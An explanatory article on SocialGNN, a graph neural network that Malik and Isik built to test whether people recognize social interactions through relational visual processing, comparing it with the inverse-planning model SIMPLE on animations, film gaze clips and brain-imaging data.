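# SocialGNN and Leyla Isik's case for relational structure in models of social perception

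## Two explanations of how people recognize social interactions

SocialGNN is a small artificial neural network that classifies social interactions in video. In its first test, it received the positions, movements and contacts of a few animated shapes and labeled the relation between two of them as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Manasi Malik and Leyla Isik built the network at Johns Hopkins University to test a claim about human vision. In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* (2023), they proposed that people can recognize an interaction by visual processing alone, without working out what anyone in the scene wants, because the visual system represents how people and objects relate to one another.

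Isik earned a doctorate at MIT. She then did postdoctoral research at MIT and Harvard with the neuroscientists Nancy Kanwisher and Gabriel Kreiman, according to the Vision Sciences Society's *2025 Elsevier/VSS Young Investigator Award* (2025). She joined Johns Hopkins in 2019 and studies how people extract social information from what they see.

*The effects of spatial relations and motion information in social scene perception* (Munin, Abassi and colleagues, 2025) defines a social interaction as requiring at least one agent who acts on purpose to change another agent's state. Viewers can't see an agent's purpose and have only bodies, positions and movements to go on, and often far less than that. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described it as a social story. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues,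 2021) gives chasing, hiding and stealing as examples of what people see in such movements.

Developmental psychologists later showed infants scenes of the same kind. In the best-known one, a circle tries to climb a hill, and a triangle either pushes it up or blocks its way. Infants of about six months already respond differently to the helper and the hinderer. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues used this scene to contrast two explanations. An infant might rely on a visual cue, recognizing help when the triangle pushes the circle in the direction it was already moving on its own. Or the infant might reason, however quickly, that the circle wants to reach the top, and that the triangle knows this and has chosen an action that makes success more likely.

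### Inferring the interaction from goals

Ullman and colleagues favoured the reasoning account and expressed it as an inverse planning model. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had set out the general framework in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. While planning starts from a goal and works out what to do, inverse planning starts from behaviour and infers the goal that would best explain it.

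In the video of the circle and the triangle, the model picks out the two agents and generates hypotheses about their goals: the circle wants to get up the hill, and the triangle wants either to help it or to stop it. For each hypothesis, the model simulates what agents with those goals would do on that hill and compares the simulated paths with the path in the video. If the triangle in the video ends up behind the circle, pushing upward, the "help" simulation matches best and the model classifies the interaction as "helping".

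The approach needs a definition of helping that does not depend on any particular movement. Ullman and colleagues defined it through rewards. The triangle's reward is

R(triangle) = ρ × E[R(circle)] − cost of the triangle's action

where E[R(circle)] is the reward that the triangle expects the circle to get. A positive ρ makes the triangle a helper and a negative ρ makes it a hinderer. Pushing someone along, clearing a boulder from the path and stepping aside look nothing like one another, but all of them can raise the other agent's expected reward, so all of them can count as help.

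To test the model, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults short videos of a large and a small agent in a maze and asked what each agent was trying to do. They compared the answers with those of inverse planning and of a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether it was shrinking. Overall, the two models correlated with human answers about equally well (0.83 for inverse planning, 0.77 for cues). They differed more in telling helping from hindering, where the correlation was 0.73 for inverse planning and 0.44 for the cue model. The cue model also generalized poorly. After it was fitted to scenes without a movable boulder, its correlation with human answers was only 0.42 on scenes with one.

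SIMPLE, the inverse planning model that later became SocialGNN's main competitor, extends the method to scenes with realistic physics. Netanyahu and colleagues introduced it together with PHASE, a set of 500 animations in which two simulated agents move among objects and walls. A hypothesis in SIMPLE specifies each agent's goal, physical strength and attitude to the other (helping, hindering or indifferent). Strength matters because an agent that fails to move a ball may be too weak or may not want to move it.

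The model begins by shortlisting hypotheses from rough visual cues, for instance how near an object finished to a possible destination and whether it had been getting nearer. A planner then chooses actions for each agent under each hypothesis, and a physics engine, the kind of software that moves bodies around in a video game, computes the resulting motion with its collisions and blocked paths. SIMPLE scores each hypothesis h against the video s with Bayes' rule:

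P(h | s) ∝ P(s | h) × P(h), where P(s | h) = exp(−β Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖)

Here sₜ is the observed state of the agents and objects at moment t, ŝₜ is the simulated state, and β is a positive constant. P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before any evidence. The further the simulation strays from the video, the closer P(s | h) gets to zero. SIMPLE then tends to pick a stretch of video that the simulation matched poorly, uses it to propose a new hypothesis, and accepts or rejects that hypothesis by a rule that favours better fits. In the 2021 tests, it ran 15 hypotheses through six rounds of this process. It correctly identified the agents' relation in 88 percent of videos, compared with 77 and 61 percent for the two neural networks that Netanyahu and colleagues tried.

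Netanyahu and colleagues concluded that motion patterns alone could not capture what the interactions meant. Others inferred that if the only models that give human answers are those that reason about goals, then people probably reason about goals too. This inference is reasonable but fragile, because it depends on how good the competing models were. A regression on ten hand-picked cues is a poor model of the human visual system, and Malik and Isik object that earlier visual models relied on overly simple shape and motion features. Two systems can also reach the same answers in different ways. Speed is another problem. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, defend SIMPLE and hold that social perception is more than visual pattern matching, but they concede that the model's many rounds of simulation probably do not describe people's rapid,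 effortless perception.

### Evidence that people see interactions

Malik and Isik use "visual" to mean that the visual system itself extracts interactions from patterns in space and time, rather than from raw pixels, before slower deliberation starts. It seems to extract animacy and causality (one ball launching another) in much the same way. On their view, people may well need to reason about minds to understand why two people are fighting, but may not need to do so to see that a fight is happening.

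Part of the evidence is behavioural. In binocular rivalry experiments, each eye sees a different picture and the two compete for awareness; pictures of social interactions have an advantage. People also find a pair of figures faster in a crowded display if the two face each other. Facing pairs also show an inversion effect, meaning that turning the picture upside down impairs recognition unusually strongly. Psychologists know this effect best from faces and treat it as a mark of specialized visual processing. In an MIT lecture, *The neural computations underlying real-world social interaction perception*, Isik (2023) pointed out that these effects do not appear when the same bodies stand back to back, or when the objects are chairs.

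*Why are social interactions found quickly in visual search tasks?* describes earlier findings of a related distortion in memory, in which viewers remember two interacting people as standing closer together than they were. None of this establishes what the visual system computes. A body turned to one side tends to draw attention to that side, so two people facing each other may be easy to find simply because each directs the viewer's eye to the other.

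Isik's own evidence comes mainly from two neighbouring brain regions. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) becomes active when people think about what someone else believes. The posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), the rear part of a long groove on the side of the brain, has different patches that respond to faces, voices and moving bodies. In *Perceiving social interactions in the posterior superior temporal sulcus*, Isik, Koldewyn and colleagues (2017) scanned 14 adults as they watched point-light figures, which are human bodies reduced to moving dots. In some clips two figures interacted, and in others they acted separately. A patch of the right pSTS responded about twice as strongly to the interacting pairs, while the TPJ showed no significant difference.

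The same participants then watched animated shapes. The pSTS patch responded more when one shape was about to help or hinder another than when shapes collided like billiard balls. It did not respond more to a lone shape pursuing a clearly visible goal than to the colliding shapes, at least during the first six seconds, which Isik and colleagues had matched most carefully for motion. This second result is a difficulty for a simple version of inverse planning, which explains interactions in terms of individual agents' goals. Walbrin, Downing and Koldewyn (2018), in *Neural responses to visually observed social interactions*, also found that the right pSTS responds most to interacting point-light pairs, but Kami Koldewyn worked on both studies, so the confirmation is not wholly independent.

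Still, the separation is a matter of degree. The pSTS patch responded slightly to stories about false beliefs, and activity patterns in the TPJ distinguished helping from hindering nearly as reliably as patterns in the pSTS did. Isik and colleagues described a peak among overlapping sensitivities and rejected the idea of an isolated module. They also left open whether the pSTS patch identifies interactions from visual cues or receives information about goals from elsewhere in the brain.

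Unlike animations of dots and triangles, everyday interactions also involve faces, speech and guesses about other people's thoughts. In 2021 Haemy Lee Masson and Isik tried to separate these factors using existing brain recordings of people watching films. One group of 17 adults had watched the first episode of the television series *Sherlock*, and another group the romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer*. Annotators marked when characters interacted, spoke or thought about someone else's mind, while software measured visual and acoustic properties such as motion and pitch. The researchers fitted a model that predicted brain activity from all these features, then refitted it with one feature missing to measure how much accuracy depended on that feature alone.

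Interactions made their strongest separate contribution along the superior temporal sulcus in both hemispheres. Characters' thinking about minds made a weaker separate contribution in the TPJ and other regions linked to such reasoning, and the two maps largely did not overlap. This is good evidence that the separation holds beyond the simplest laboratory stimuli, but weaker evidence that the process is visual. Films have soundtracks, and Isik noted that the labels for interaction and speech correlated at roughly 0.8.

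### The failure of visual networks and the case for relations

If recognizing an interaction is a visual process, a good artificial visual system should be able to learn it. In the MIT lecture, Isik described it as a puzzle that standard networks excelled at recognizing objects but performed poorly on interactions. This was true of both convolutional networks, which build up patterns from small regions of an image, and recurrent networks, which carry information from one video frame to the next. Some researchers took this as a sign that the task requires explicit knowledge of goals and physics. Malik and Isik suspected that the networks lacked something simpler.

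They started from the premise that an interaction is a relation. Even a detailed description of each person's body, posture and motion leaves out how far apart the two are, whether they face each other and whether one moves in response to the other. People evidently use this kind of information. *Incidental visual processing of spatiotemporal cues in communicative interactions* reviews experiments with point-light figures in which observers relied on the speed of the arms, feet and hips, and especially on how the two figures' actions were coordinated in time.

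A graph represents relations using nodes, which stand for items, and edges, which link items that have some chosen relation. In the hill scene, the circle and the triangle would each be a node carrying information about that shape's position, speed and size, and an edge would join the two nodes whenever the shapes touched. A frame with more agents and objects gives a larger graph of the same form.

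A graph neural network processes such a structure by applying the same learned function to every edge, with the information from the nodes at both ends as input. What it learns about contact between one pair of entities therefore applies to every other pair. An ordinary network receives the features of all the entities in one long list, so it may have to learn separately what it means for the first entity to touch the third and for the second to touch the fourth, although a viewer would see the same kind of event in both cases.

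This advantage is called a relational inductive bias. Many possible rules fit any finite set of training examples, so a learning system needs a built-in preference among them, which is its inductive bias. A relational bias makes the system learn in terms of entities and the relations between them. It contains no information about what helping is or what goals a triangle might have.

Graph structure alone had not been enough to match SIMPLE in 2021. The Actor Relation Graph, one of the two networks that SIMPLE outperformed, was a graph neural network. It classified relations less accurately than the other network, which had no graph, though it did somewhat better on goals. Malik and Isik respond that earlier graph models of this kind either discarded the order of events or needed labels for intermediate moments, which made them poorly suited to judging an event that unfolds over many seconds.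 SocialGNN therefore combines a graph network with a recurrent one.

If Malik and Isik's hypothesis is right, and two recurrent networks learn from the same visual features and human judgments but only one computes over a graph, that one should match people's judgments more often. It should also do nearly as well as SIMPLE without simulating anyone's goals. This result wouldn't show whether people simulate goals as well, but the poor record of earlier visual networks would no longer be a reason to think that they have to.

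## How SocialGNN turns a video into a judgment

Malik and Isik tested this prediction on two sets of videos. In one, animated shapes push, carry and bump into things, and SocialGNN's edges represent touch. In the other, actors in films and television shows look at one another and at objects, and the edges represent gaze. The model processes both sets in nearly the same steps.

### The animations and the people who rated them

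Each animation in PHASE contains two agents, walls, four landmarks, and two objects that the agents can carry or push. Netanyahu and colleagues gave each agent either a physical goal, such as taking an object to a landmark, or a social goal of helping or hindering the other agent. Software then computed the agents' movements. Malik and Isik use 400 of the videos as a standard set and the other 100 as a generalization set. In the generalization set, 80 videos have wall layouts that don't appear in the standard set, and nine show types of interaction that are missing from it.

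Malik and Isik recruited 421 people online to judge the videos as friendly, neutral or adversarial, rather than taking these labels from the agents' social goals. Each person saw one example of each kind of relationship and then rated 20 videos, with the three examples mixed in again to check attention. After removing people who failed the check or did not finish, the researchers had 308 raters and at least ten ratings per video. The instructions called the agents "creatures" and did not mention that they had goals. The networks had to learn to predict the most common rating of each video.

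Using human ratings made sense because people often disagreed with the simulator's neutral labels. Of the 296 videos generated with neutral goals, the most common rating was friendly for 80 and adversarial for 120. For example, if both agents had the goal of taking the blue ball to the green landmark, the simulator's label was neutral, but a viewer could easily see two creatures cooperating. People agreed with the label much more often when an agent had a social goal. They did so for 114 of the 129 friendly videos and 67 of the 75 adversarial ones.

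Netanyahu and colleagues had also defined a broader label for the agents' relationship, which counts a shared goal as friendly and conflicting goals as adversarial. It gives 200 friendly, 192 adversarial and 108 neutral videos, very close to the 198, 190 and 112 from people's ratings. Similar totals don't guarantee agreement on individual videos, but people's ratings probably matched this label much better than they matched the simulator's record of who meant to help or hinder.

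Raters also disagreed with one another. Malik and Isik measure human agreement as the share of raters who gave a video its most common rating, averaged over all videos. If eight out of ten people call a video friendly, its agreement is 0.8. They use the average as a practical ceiling for the models, though a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 1.

### The film and television clips

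The second set is VACATION, short for "video gaze communication". In *Understanding Human Gaze Communication by Spatio-Temporal Graph Reasoning*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019) took 300 videos from more than 50 well-known television shows and films, including *The Big Bang Theory* and *Harry Potter*. In each of almost 97,000 frames, annotators drew boxes around faces and key objects and marked what each person was looking at.

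The annotators also labeled gaze communication as one of five types: non-communicative gaze, mutual gaze, gaze aversion (breaking off eye contact), gaze following, and joint attention, in which two people knowingly look at the same thing. Two annotators worked separately and a specialist settled their disagreements, so VACATION's labels are expert judgments, unlike PHASE's, which come from ten or more ordinary viewers.

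Malik and Isik cut 299 of these videos into clips that each contained one type of gaze. They kept clips with at least two people and at most five entities, which left about 740 clips for training and 215 for testing in each random split of the data. In one task, the networks had to tell communicative from non-communicative gaze, and in the other, they had to identify which of the five types a clip contained.

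### From a frame to a graph

In PHASE, each node of SocialGNN's graph holds an entity's position, velocity, angle and size, and whether it is an agent or an object. In VACATION, each node holds 25 numbers. Four give the position and size of the box around a person or object, one gives which of the two it is, and 20 summarize what is inside the box.

Those 20 numbers come from VGG19, a convolutional network trained to recognize objects in photographs. Malik and Isik fed it the pixels inside each box and compressed the output of its second-to-last layer with principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measurements with a few that keep as much of the variation as possible. Qin, Malik and Isik (2025), in *Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior and Neural Responses to Complex Social Scenes*, report that the 20 numbers retain only half of the variation.

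An edge is either present or absent. In PHASE, two entities that touch get an edge in each direction. In VACATION, an edge runs from the person who is looking to the person or object they are looking at, so an unreturned look produces only one edge.

### From graphs to a judgment

The network then processes every edge in the frame. For an edge from a sender i to a receiver j, it computes

eᵢⱼ = W[xᵢ, xⱼ, c] + b

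where xᵢ and xⱼ are the features of the two nodes and c is the context, meaning the coordinates of the walls and landmarks in PHASE. VACATION has no such context. The square brackets join the lists end to end, and W and b are numbers that the network learns in training. The result, eᵢⱼ, has 64 numbers in PHASE and 12 in VACATION, according to *Relational Visual Representations Underly Human Social Interaction Recognition*, the supplement to the 2023 paper.

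SocialGNN uses the same W and b for every edge, which gives it a relational inductive bias. In VACATION, the input from two nodes is 50 numbers and the output is 12, so W contains 600 weights. The model uses the same 600 for all 20 ordered pairs that five entities can form. Separate weights for each pair would total 12,000, which is a lot to learn from 740 clips.

The calculation is linear, so it can subtract one agent's position or velocity from another's, but it can't compute the distance between them, which requires squaring. The next stage has to compute anything more complicated.

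The number of edges changes from frame to frame, while the next stage needs an input of constant length. SocialGNN therefore joins the edge results into one list and fills the remaining places with zeros:

gₜ = [e₁, e₂, …, eₘ, 0, …, 0]

Here m is the number of edges in frame t. The list goes to a long short-term memory unit (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its previous state it keeps and how much new information it adds:

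zₜ = LSTM(gₜ, zₜ₋₁)

The state zₜ has 16 numbers in PHASE and 6 in VACATION. After the last frame, T, a linear classifier turns the state into one score for each possible answer:

scores = U z_T + d

U and d are also learned, and the model's judgment is the answer with the highest score. That judgment therefore depends on 16 numbers, for an animation that can last up to 25 seconds.

Training makes 150 passes through the videos and adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors. In PHASE, errors on neutral videos count double because those videos are less common. The network learns only from the final label of each video or clip.

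### One frame worked by hand

In an example frame from Malik and Isik, a red agent and a green agent are both touching a blue object, while a pink object lies elsewhere. The four entities form twelve ordered pairs, but only four pairs become edges: red to blue, blue to red, green to blue and blue to green. The agents aren't touching each other, so no edge joins them directly.

The network runs its edge calculation four times, first on the features of red and blue, then on blue and red, and so on. This produces 4 × 64 = 256 numbers. If the list has room for all twelve pairs, 512 zeros fill the remaining places, and the LSTM receives 768 numbers for the frame.

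This graph would look the same whether the agents were carrying the blue object together or fighting over it. Ying and colleagues describe tugs-of-war in PHASE in which both agents stay attached to one object but pull it in opposite directions. To tell cooperation from conflict, SocialGNN has to use the positions and velocities encoded in the edges and how they change over the following frames.

The pink object has no edge, so its features enter none of the four calculations and the LSTM receives nothing about it in this frame. The edges therefore also determine which objects the LSTM receives information about. Walls and landmarks enter the calculation only together with an edge, so a frame in which nothing touches produces only zeros. If one agent chased another across the screen without catching it or touching anything, the LSTM in this version of SocialGNN would receive only zeros for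 the length of the chase. This is a reading of the published design, not an effect that Malik and Isik measured.

### The version for real videos

The selection effect doesn't carry over to VACATION, where Malik and Isik used a modified model. The gaze labels belong to individual people, so this version bases its judgment on nodes. It computes the edges as before and then updates each node:

x′ᵢ = V[xᵢ, Σe] + a

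Σe is the sum of the results for all edges that node i belongs to, and V and a are learned numbers shared by all nodes. The LSTM then receives the updated nodes instead of the edges. If a person looks at nobody and nobody looks at them, they have no edges, but their own features xᵢ still reach the LSTM. Isik Lab's public code, *SocialGNN*, includes both versions as SocialGNN_E (edges) and SocialGNN_V (nodes).

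### The networks used for comparison

Malik and Isik compared SocialGNN with three simpler networks that receive different information:

| Model | Entity features | List of edges | Graph computation | Numbers per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on version |
| VisualRNN | Yes | No | No | 52 in PHASE, 125 in VACATION |
| VisualRNN-Rel | Yes | Yes | No | 64 in PHASE, 145 in VACATION |
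| VGG19 | No, whole frames only | No | No | 1,500 after compression (VACATION only) |

VisualRNN joins the features of all the entities into one list and passes it to an LSTM the same size as SocialGNN's. In PHASE, it also receives the coordinates of the walls and landmarks. It has no direct information about who is touching or looking at whom. It could in principle infer contact in PHASE from positions and sizes, but gaze in VACATION is much harder to recover because the only clues are the boxes and the 20 numbers that summarize each entity's appearance. If SocialGNN beats VisualRNN on VACATION, the reason could be the additional gaze information or the graph computation.

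VisualRNN-Rel helps separate these explanations. It receives the same list as VisualRNN, plus a one or a zero for every ordered pair to show whether that edge is present. This adds 12 numbers in PHASE and 20 in VACATION. VisualRNN-Rel therefore has the information in SocialGNN's graph but doesn't apply a shared function to the edges.

The match is less exact for the edge-based version in PHASE. In the frame with the blue object, VisualRNN-Rel receives four ones and eight zeros along with the features of all four entities, including the pink object that SocialGNN leaves out. An advantage for SocialGNN could come from the shared function, the removal of distracting features, or both. The node-based version keeps every entity's features, so it allows a cleaner comparison.

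The VGG19 baseline is a much less controlled comparison. Malik and Isik gave the network whole frames, compressed its output to 1,500 numbers, averaged them over the clip and used the averages to train a linear classifier. Averaging discards the order of events, and the network doesn't receive boxes or gaze directions. Only the classifier was trained on gaze, while VGG19 kept its weights from object recognition. A poor score would show that features for recognizing objects aren't enough, but it wouldn't show which of the missing elements mattered.

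### What the models receive ready-made

SocialGNN is given the entities and edges rather than finding them in the pixels. Its PHASE inputs come from the simulator's exact records, which is why *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) calls them "privileged". That paper mistakenly says that VisualRNN takes raw pixels as input. VisualRNN and SIMPLE, the inverse planning model, use the same records as SocialGNN, so none of the three has to detect the shapes.

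In VACATION, human annotators supplied the boxes and gaze directions and chose which objects were important enough to mark. Only the 20 appearance numbers come from pixels. Malik and Isik respond that existing computer vision methods can extract all the annotated information from the image. That is easy to accept for colored shapes on a plain background, but it's a bigger assumption for film scenes, where the annotators used their own social perception to decide where an actor was looking.

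The gaze edges are also closely related to the labels the model has to predict. Fan and colleagues define mutual gaze as two people looking into each other's eyes, which in the graph is a pair of edges running in opposite directions. Other labels are harder to infer. Gaze aversion, for instance, begins with mutual gaze and continues with one person looking away, so the LSTM has to track how the edges change over time.

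## How closely SocialGNN matches human judgments and brain responses

SocialGNN matched human judgments far more often than similar networks without a graph did. The accuracies below are calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers that Malik and Isik published for the node-based version of SocialGNN. The last row gives the score of a model that always chose the most common answer.

| Accuracy (%) | PHASE standard | PHASE generalization | VACATION, communicative or not | VACATION, five types |
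|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGNN | 78 | 76 | 67 | 38 |
| VisualRNN | 61 | 48 | 57 | 25 |
| VisualRNN-Rel | 60 | 42 | 56 | 24 |
| SIMPLE | 67 | 83 | – | – |
| VGG19 | – | – | 50 | 26 |
| Most common answer | 40 | 37 | 61 | 39 |

### The animations

Human agreement on the animations is about 80 percent, according to Isik's MIT lecture, so SocialGNN came close to the practical maximum. Malik and Isik found that the edge-based version, which performs similarly, beat both VisualRNN and SIMPLE on the standard set (p = 0.002 in each case). That is the lowest p-value their test can give with ten random splits of the videos, and it means that SocialGNN did better than both models in all ten. The splits reuse the same 400 videos, though, so the ten results are not independent.

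Giving VisualRNN-Rel a list of which entities were touching did not improve its performance. Like these networks, the node-based version of SocialGNN includes every object, so it most likely outperforms them because of how it processes contact. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qin and colleagues later got similar accuracy from a network that received only the list of edges.

Much of SocialGNN's lead came from neutral videos. On the generalization set, it classified 21 of the 27 neutral videos correctly, compared with four for VisualRNN and five for VisualRNN-Rel. The networks without a graph tended to classify videos that people judged neutral as friendly or hostile.

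SIMPLE scored higher than SocialGNN on the generalization set, but a gap of seven videos in 100 could easily be chance, and Qin and colleagues found the two models about level after retuning SocialGNN. SIMPLE's entire lead came from the 36 adversarial videos, of which SocialGNN classified 11 as friendly and SIMPLE only one. Both models got 21 neutral videos right, and SocialGNN got one more friendly video right than SIMPLE.

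When Malik and Isik removed every edge except the one between the two agents, the edge-based version of SocialGNN did very poorly, even though the task is to judge the relation between those agents. They concluded that a model must also represent how the agents interact with objects. That is plausible, but the poor performance partly follows from the network's design. Two agents fighting over a ball may touch only the ball, and in those frames the reduced network receives no information.

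Their test of the node-based version is more useful. They passed only the two agents' nodes to the recurrent stage, but those nodes still included information from the agents' edges to objects. Accuracy didn't drop, so the network didn't need separate descriptions of the objects as long as the agents' nodes reflected contact with them.

### The film and television clips

The raw accuracies on VACATION are misleading because some labels are more common than others. About 61 percent of the test cases show communicative gaze, so a model that always answered "communicative" would beat every network except SocialGNN. In the five-way task, a model that always answered "non-communicative" would score 39 percent, slightly more than SocialGNN. Malik and Isik compared the networks with chance levels of 50 and 20 percent, which don't account for this imbalance.

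However, they gave errors on rare labels extra weight in training, so a mistake on gaze aversion counted 5.69 times as much as one on non-communicative gaze. Average recall is therefore a better measure than raw accuracy. It is the percentage of each label's examples that a network identifies correctly, averaged so that every label counts equally. Always giving the same answer scores 50 percent on the two-way task and 20 percent on the five-way task. SocialGNN scores 67 and 43 percent, VisualRNN 56 and 32, and VisualRNN-Rel 55 and 31. SocialGNN thus beats VisualRNN by about 11 points on both tasks, though its performance is still modest.

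SocialGNN outperformed VisualRNN most on mutual gaze, identifying 60 percent of cases compared with VisualRNN's 18 percent. SocialGNN's gaze edges encode this label almost directly.

SocialGNN did worst on joint attention, the label that depends most on what the two people know about each other. Here VisualRNN did better, identifying 32 percent of cases to SocialGNN's 14 percent. Fan and colleagues distinguish joint attention from gaze following by whether both people know that they are sharing something. Both situations can produce two edges pointing at the same object, and SocialGNN labeled more than a third of the joint attention cases as gaze following.

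Two studies tested how well a network can perform using the edges alone. Fan and colleagues gave a network only gaze links on a related task, labeling individual frames with one of six types. It scored 33 percent, while their full graph network scored 55 percent. This suggests the links are not enough, but their model had to estimate them, whereas SocialGNN receives links marked by human annotators. With the annotated links, Qin and colleagues' edge-only network outperformed SocialGNN at telling communicative from non-communicative gaze.

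However, access to the edges can't by itself explain SocialGNN's lead over VisualRNN, because VisualRNN-Rel had the same edges and did no better than VisualRNN. Having those edges makes VisualRNN-Rel a fairer control than VGG19, which had no gaze information.

Malik and Isik acknowledge that SocialGNN remains far from human performance on these clips, and they expect better descriptions of the people and objects to help all the networks. They trained a separate network for each set of videos. The same basic design works for both animations and film scenes, but there is no evidence that what SocialGNN learns from one carries over to the other.

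### Comparing patterns of judgment

Two models can be equally accurate but represent different pairs of videos as similar. Malik and Isik examined this with representational similarity analysis, which tests whether pairs of videos that are similar in one system are also similar in the other.

Suppose eight people rate a video as friendly, none as neutral and two as adversarial. Its human representation is (0.8, 0, 0.2). The difference between videos a and b is

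d(a, b) = 1 − r(a, b)

where r is the Pearson correlation between their representations. A second video with ratings of (0.9, 0.1, 0) differs from the first by only 0.06, while one with ratings of (0.2, 0, 0.8) differs from it by 1.04. A set of 100 videos gives 4,950 such differences.

Malik and Isik calculated the same differences for each model. They represented each video by the 16 numbers in SocialGNN's final state, or by the three probabilities SIMPLE assigned to friendly, neutral and adversarial. They then ranked the pairs of videos from most alike to most different and measured how well each model's ranking correlated with the human ranking. Unlike accuracy, this measure takes account of disagreement among raters.

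| Correlation | Standard set | Generalization set |
|---|---|---|
| SocialGNN with people | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| SIMPLE with people | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| SocialGNN with SIMPLE | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SocialGNN with people, controlling for SIMPLE | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| SIMPLE with people, controlling for SocialGNN | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The last two rows are semi-partial correlations. Each measures how strongly human judgments correlate with one model's predictions after removing the part that the other model can predict. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in human judgments that one model explains and the other does not. On the standard set, this is about 18 percent for SocialGNN and 2 percent for SIMPLE. On the generalization set, it is about 12 percent for SocialGNN and 11 percent for SIMPLE.

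SocialGNN therefore does more than reach SIMPLE's conclusions with less computation. Malik and Isik infer that people combine perceptual strategies with reasoning about minds. The results are compatible with that inference but don't prove it. Each model would also explain something the other missed if people used a single process and both models approximated it imperfectly, with different errors.

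### Computing cost and built-in knowledge

SIMPLE needed thousands of times as much running time and memory as SocialGNN to judge a sample of 25 videos, which counts against it as a theory of rapid perception. But SocialGNN had the advantage of training on people's ratings of 300 or 400 similar animations, while SIMPLE had no human ratings to learn from. Some of SocialGNN's agreement with people may therefore reflect rating habits it picked up in training.

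SIMPLE has a different advantage, because its planner and physics engine are like those that generated the animations, and it has a list of the goals an agent might have. Neither model therefore shows how a person who has never seen a PHASE animation can understand one immediately.

### Adding goals to the test

In March 2026, Ying and colleagues compared the two models on a harder task and concluded firmly in favor of SIMPLE. Their team includes all five researchers who introduced SIMPLE and PHASE. They asked 200 people to watch PHASE animations, judge the agents' relation, and choose each agent's goal from a list of 36, such as taking the blue object to the red landmark. Twenty people rated each of the 100 test videos.

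The original SocialGNN can't predict agents' goals, so Ying and colleagues extended it. They turned the landmarks into nodes, added edges between landmarks and nearby entities, and gave the network a second output for goals. They retrained it on the goals and relations that the simulator recorded. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that takes video and text, without training it on PHASE.

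People correctly identified 89 percent of the relations and 78 percent of the goals, according to the simulator's labels. SIMPLE was the most accurate model on both. Ying and colleagues also compared the probability each model gave to an answer with the share of people who chose it. SIMPLE's correlation with people was 0.78 for relations and 0.82 for goals, while every other model, including SocialGNN and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was below 0.6 on both.

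The models differed most on "competing" scenes, where two agents want to take the same object to different places. SIMPLE got the relation right in 91 percent of them and SocialGNN in none. Ying and colleagues attribute this to tugs-of-war, which can look much like joint carrying. SIMPLE's margins of error suggest that there were only about 11 such videos, but the weakness is probably real, because calling adversarial videos friendly was also SocialGNN's most common error on the 2023 generalization set, when its training labels came from people.

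The new results do not overturn the 2023 ones, because the task was different in several ways:

- In 2023, SocialGNN learned from human ratings and only had to judge the relation. In 2026, it learned from the simulator's labels and had to infer two goals as well.
- With 36 possible goals, the training videos contained fewer than 30 examples of each on average. That is very little for a network that has to learn everything from examples.
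- The 2026 participants, unlike those in 2023, had to name the agents' goals, which may have encouraged them to reason about minds.

Training on the simulator's labels makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because SocialGNN no longer has the advantage of having learned from human ratings. But Malik and Isik never proposed that vision alone reveals exactly what an agent wants, so poor performance on goals is weaker evidence against their hypothesis than the errors on competing scenes, where people readily see a conflict.

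Ying and colleagues also tested a version of inverse planning without physics, which used only simple facts such as whether an agent was touching an object. It did well at recognizing neutral relations when the agents had independent goals, but it identified only 35 percent of the goals in those scenes. Ying and colleagues accept that people may not need detailed simulation for simple social judgments. Google has released newer models since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model's low score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

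### Looking for the two models in the brain

If people combine visual processing with reasoning about goals, the two might take place in different parts of the brain. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*. They predicted that SocialGNN would best match the pSTS, which responds when people see interactions, and that SIMPLE would best match the TPJ, which is linked to reasoning about other minds. They registered the prediction and the main analyses before analyzing the data.

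The researchers scanned 29 adults and analyzed 25, excluding four under rules set in advance. Participants watched 50 ten-second PHASE clips, usually five times each, and were told to pay attention to the relationship between the two "creatures". The researchers used separate tasks to locate each person's pSTS and TPJ. They then used representational similarity analysis to test whether clips that a model represented similarly also produced similar patterns of activity in a brain region.

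The researchers chose the clips to make the models easier to tell apart. From the 84 generalization videos that were long enough, they drew 1,000 random sets of 50 and looked for one in which the two models correlated weakly with each other but strongly with human ratings. In the chosen set, the models correlated at 0.27, compared with 0.40 in the full generalization set. This is a sensible way to separate two theories, but each model's unique contribution may be larger here than in a typical set of videos.

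Both models matched the right pSTS and the right TPJ, with no significant difference between them in either region, so the predicted division did not appear. Each model also explained variation in both regions that the other did not. The result held when Malik and colleagues excluded the small area where the two regions overlapped. Both models still matched both regions after the researchers controlled for motion in the clips and activity in early visual areas.

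ControlRNN, as Malik and colleagues call VisualRNN in this study, matched neither region, although it matched a nearby area that responds to motion. They conclude that relational processing is necessary to match these social regions. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because ControlRNN lacks both the graph computation and the list of contacts, and the study had no equivalent of VisualRNN-Rel to separate their effects. VisualRNN also predicted human ratings poorly on the generalization set. Those ratings matched both brain regions, so a network that predicts them poorly would probably match the regions poorly too, whatever the reason for its errors.

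The same problem affects the positive results. The researchers selected clips on which both models agreed well with human ratings, and the participants were judging relationships as they watched. Some of the match between models and brain could therefore reflect the judgments people reached rather than how they reached them. But a shared judgment alone would not easily explain why each model captures something different.

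An unplanned, exploratory analysis divided each clip into five two-second windows. In the right pSTS, SocialGNN's unique match with brain activity rose early and then fell, while SIMPLE's grew gradually over the clip. The difference between these time courses was statistically significant. The right TPJ showed a similar pattern that was not quite significant (p = 0.062).

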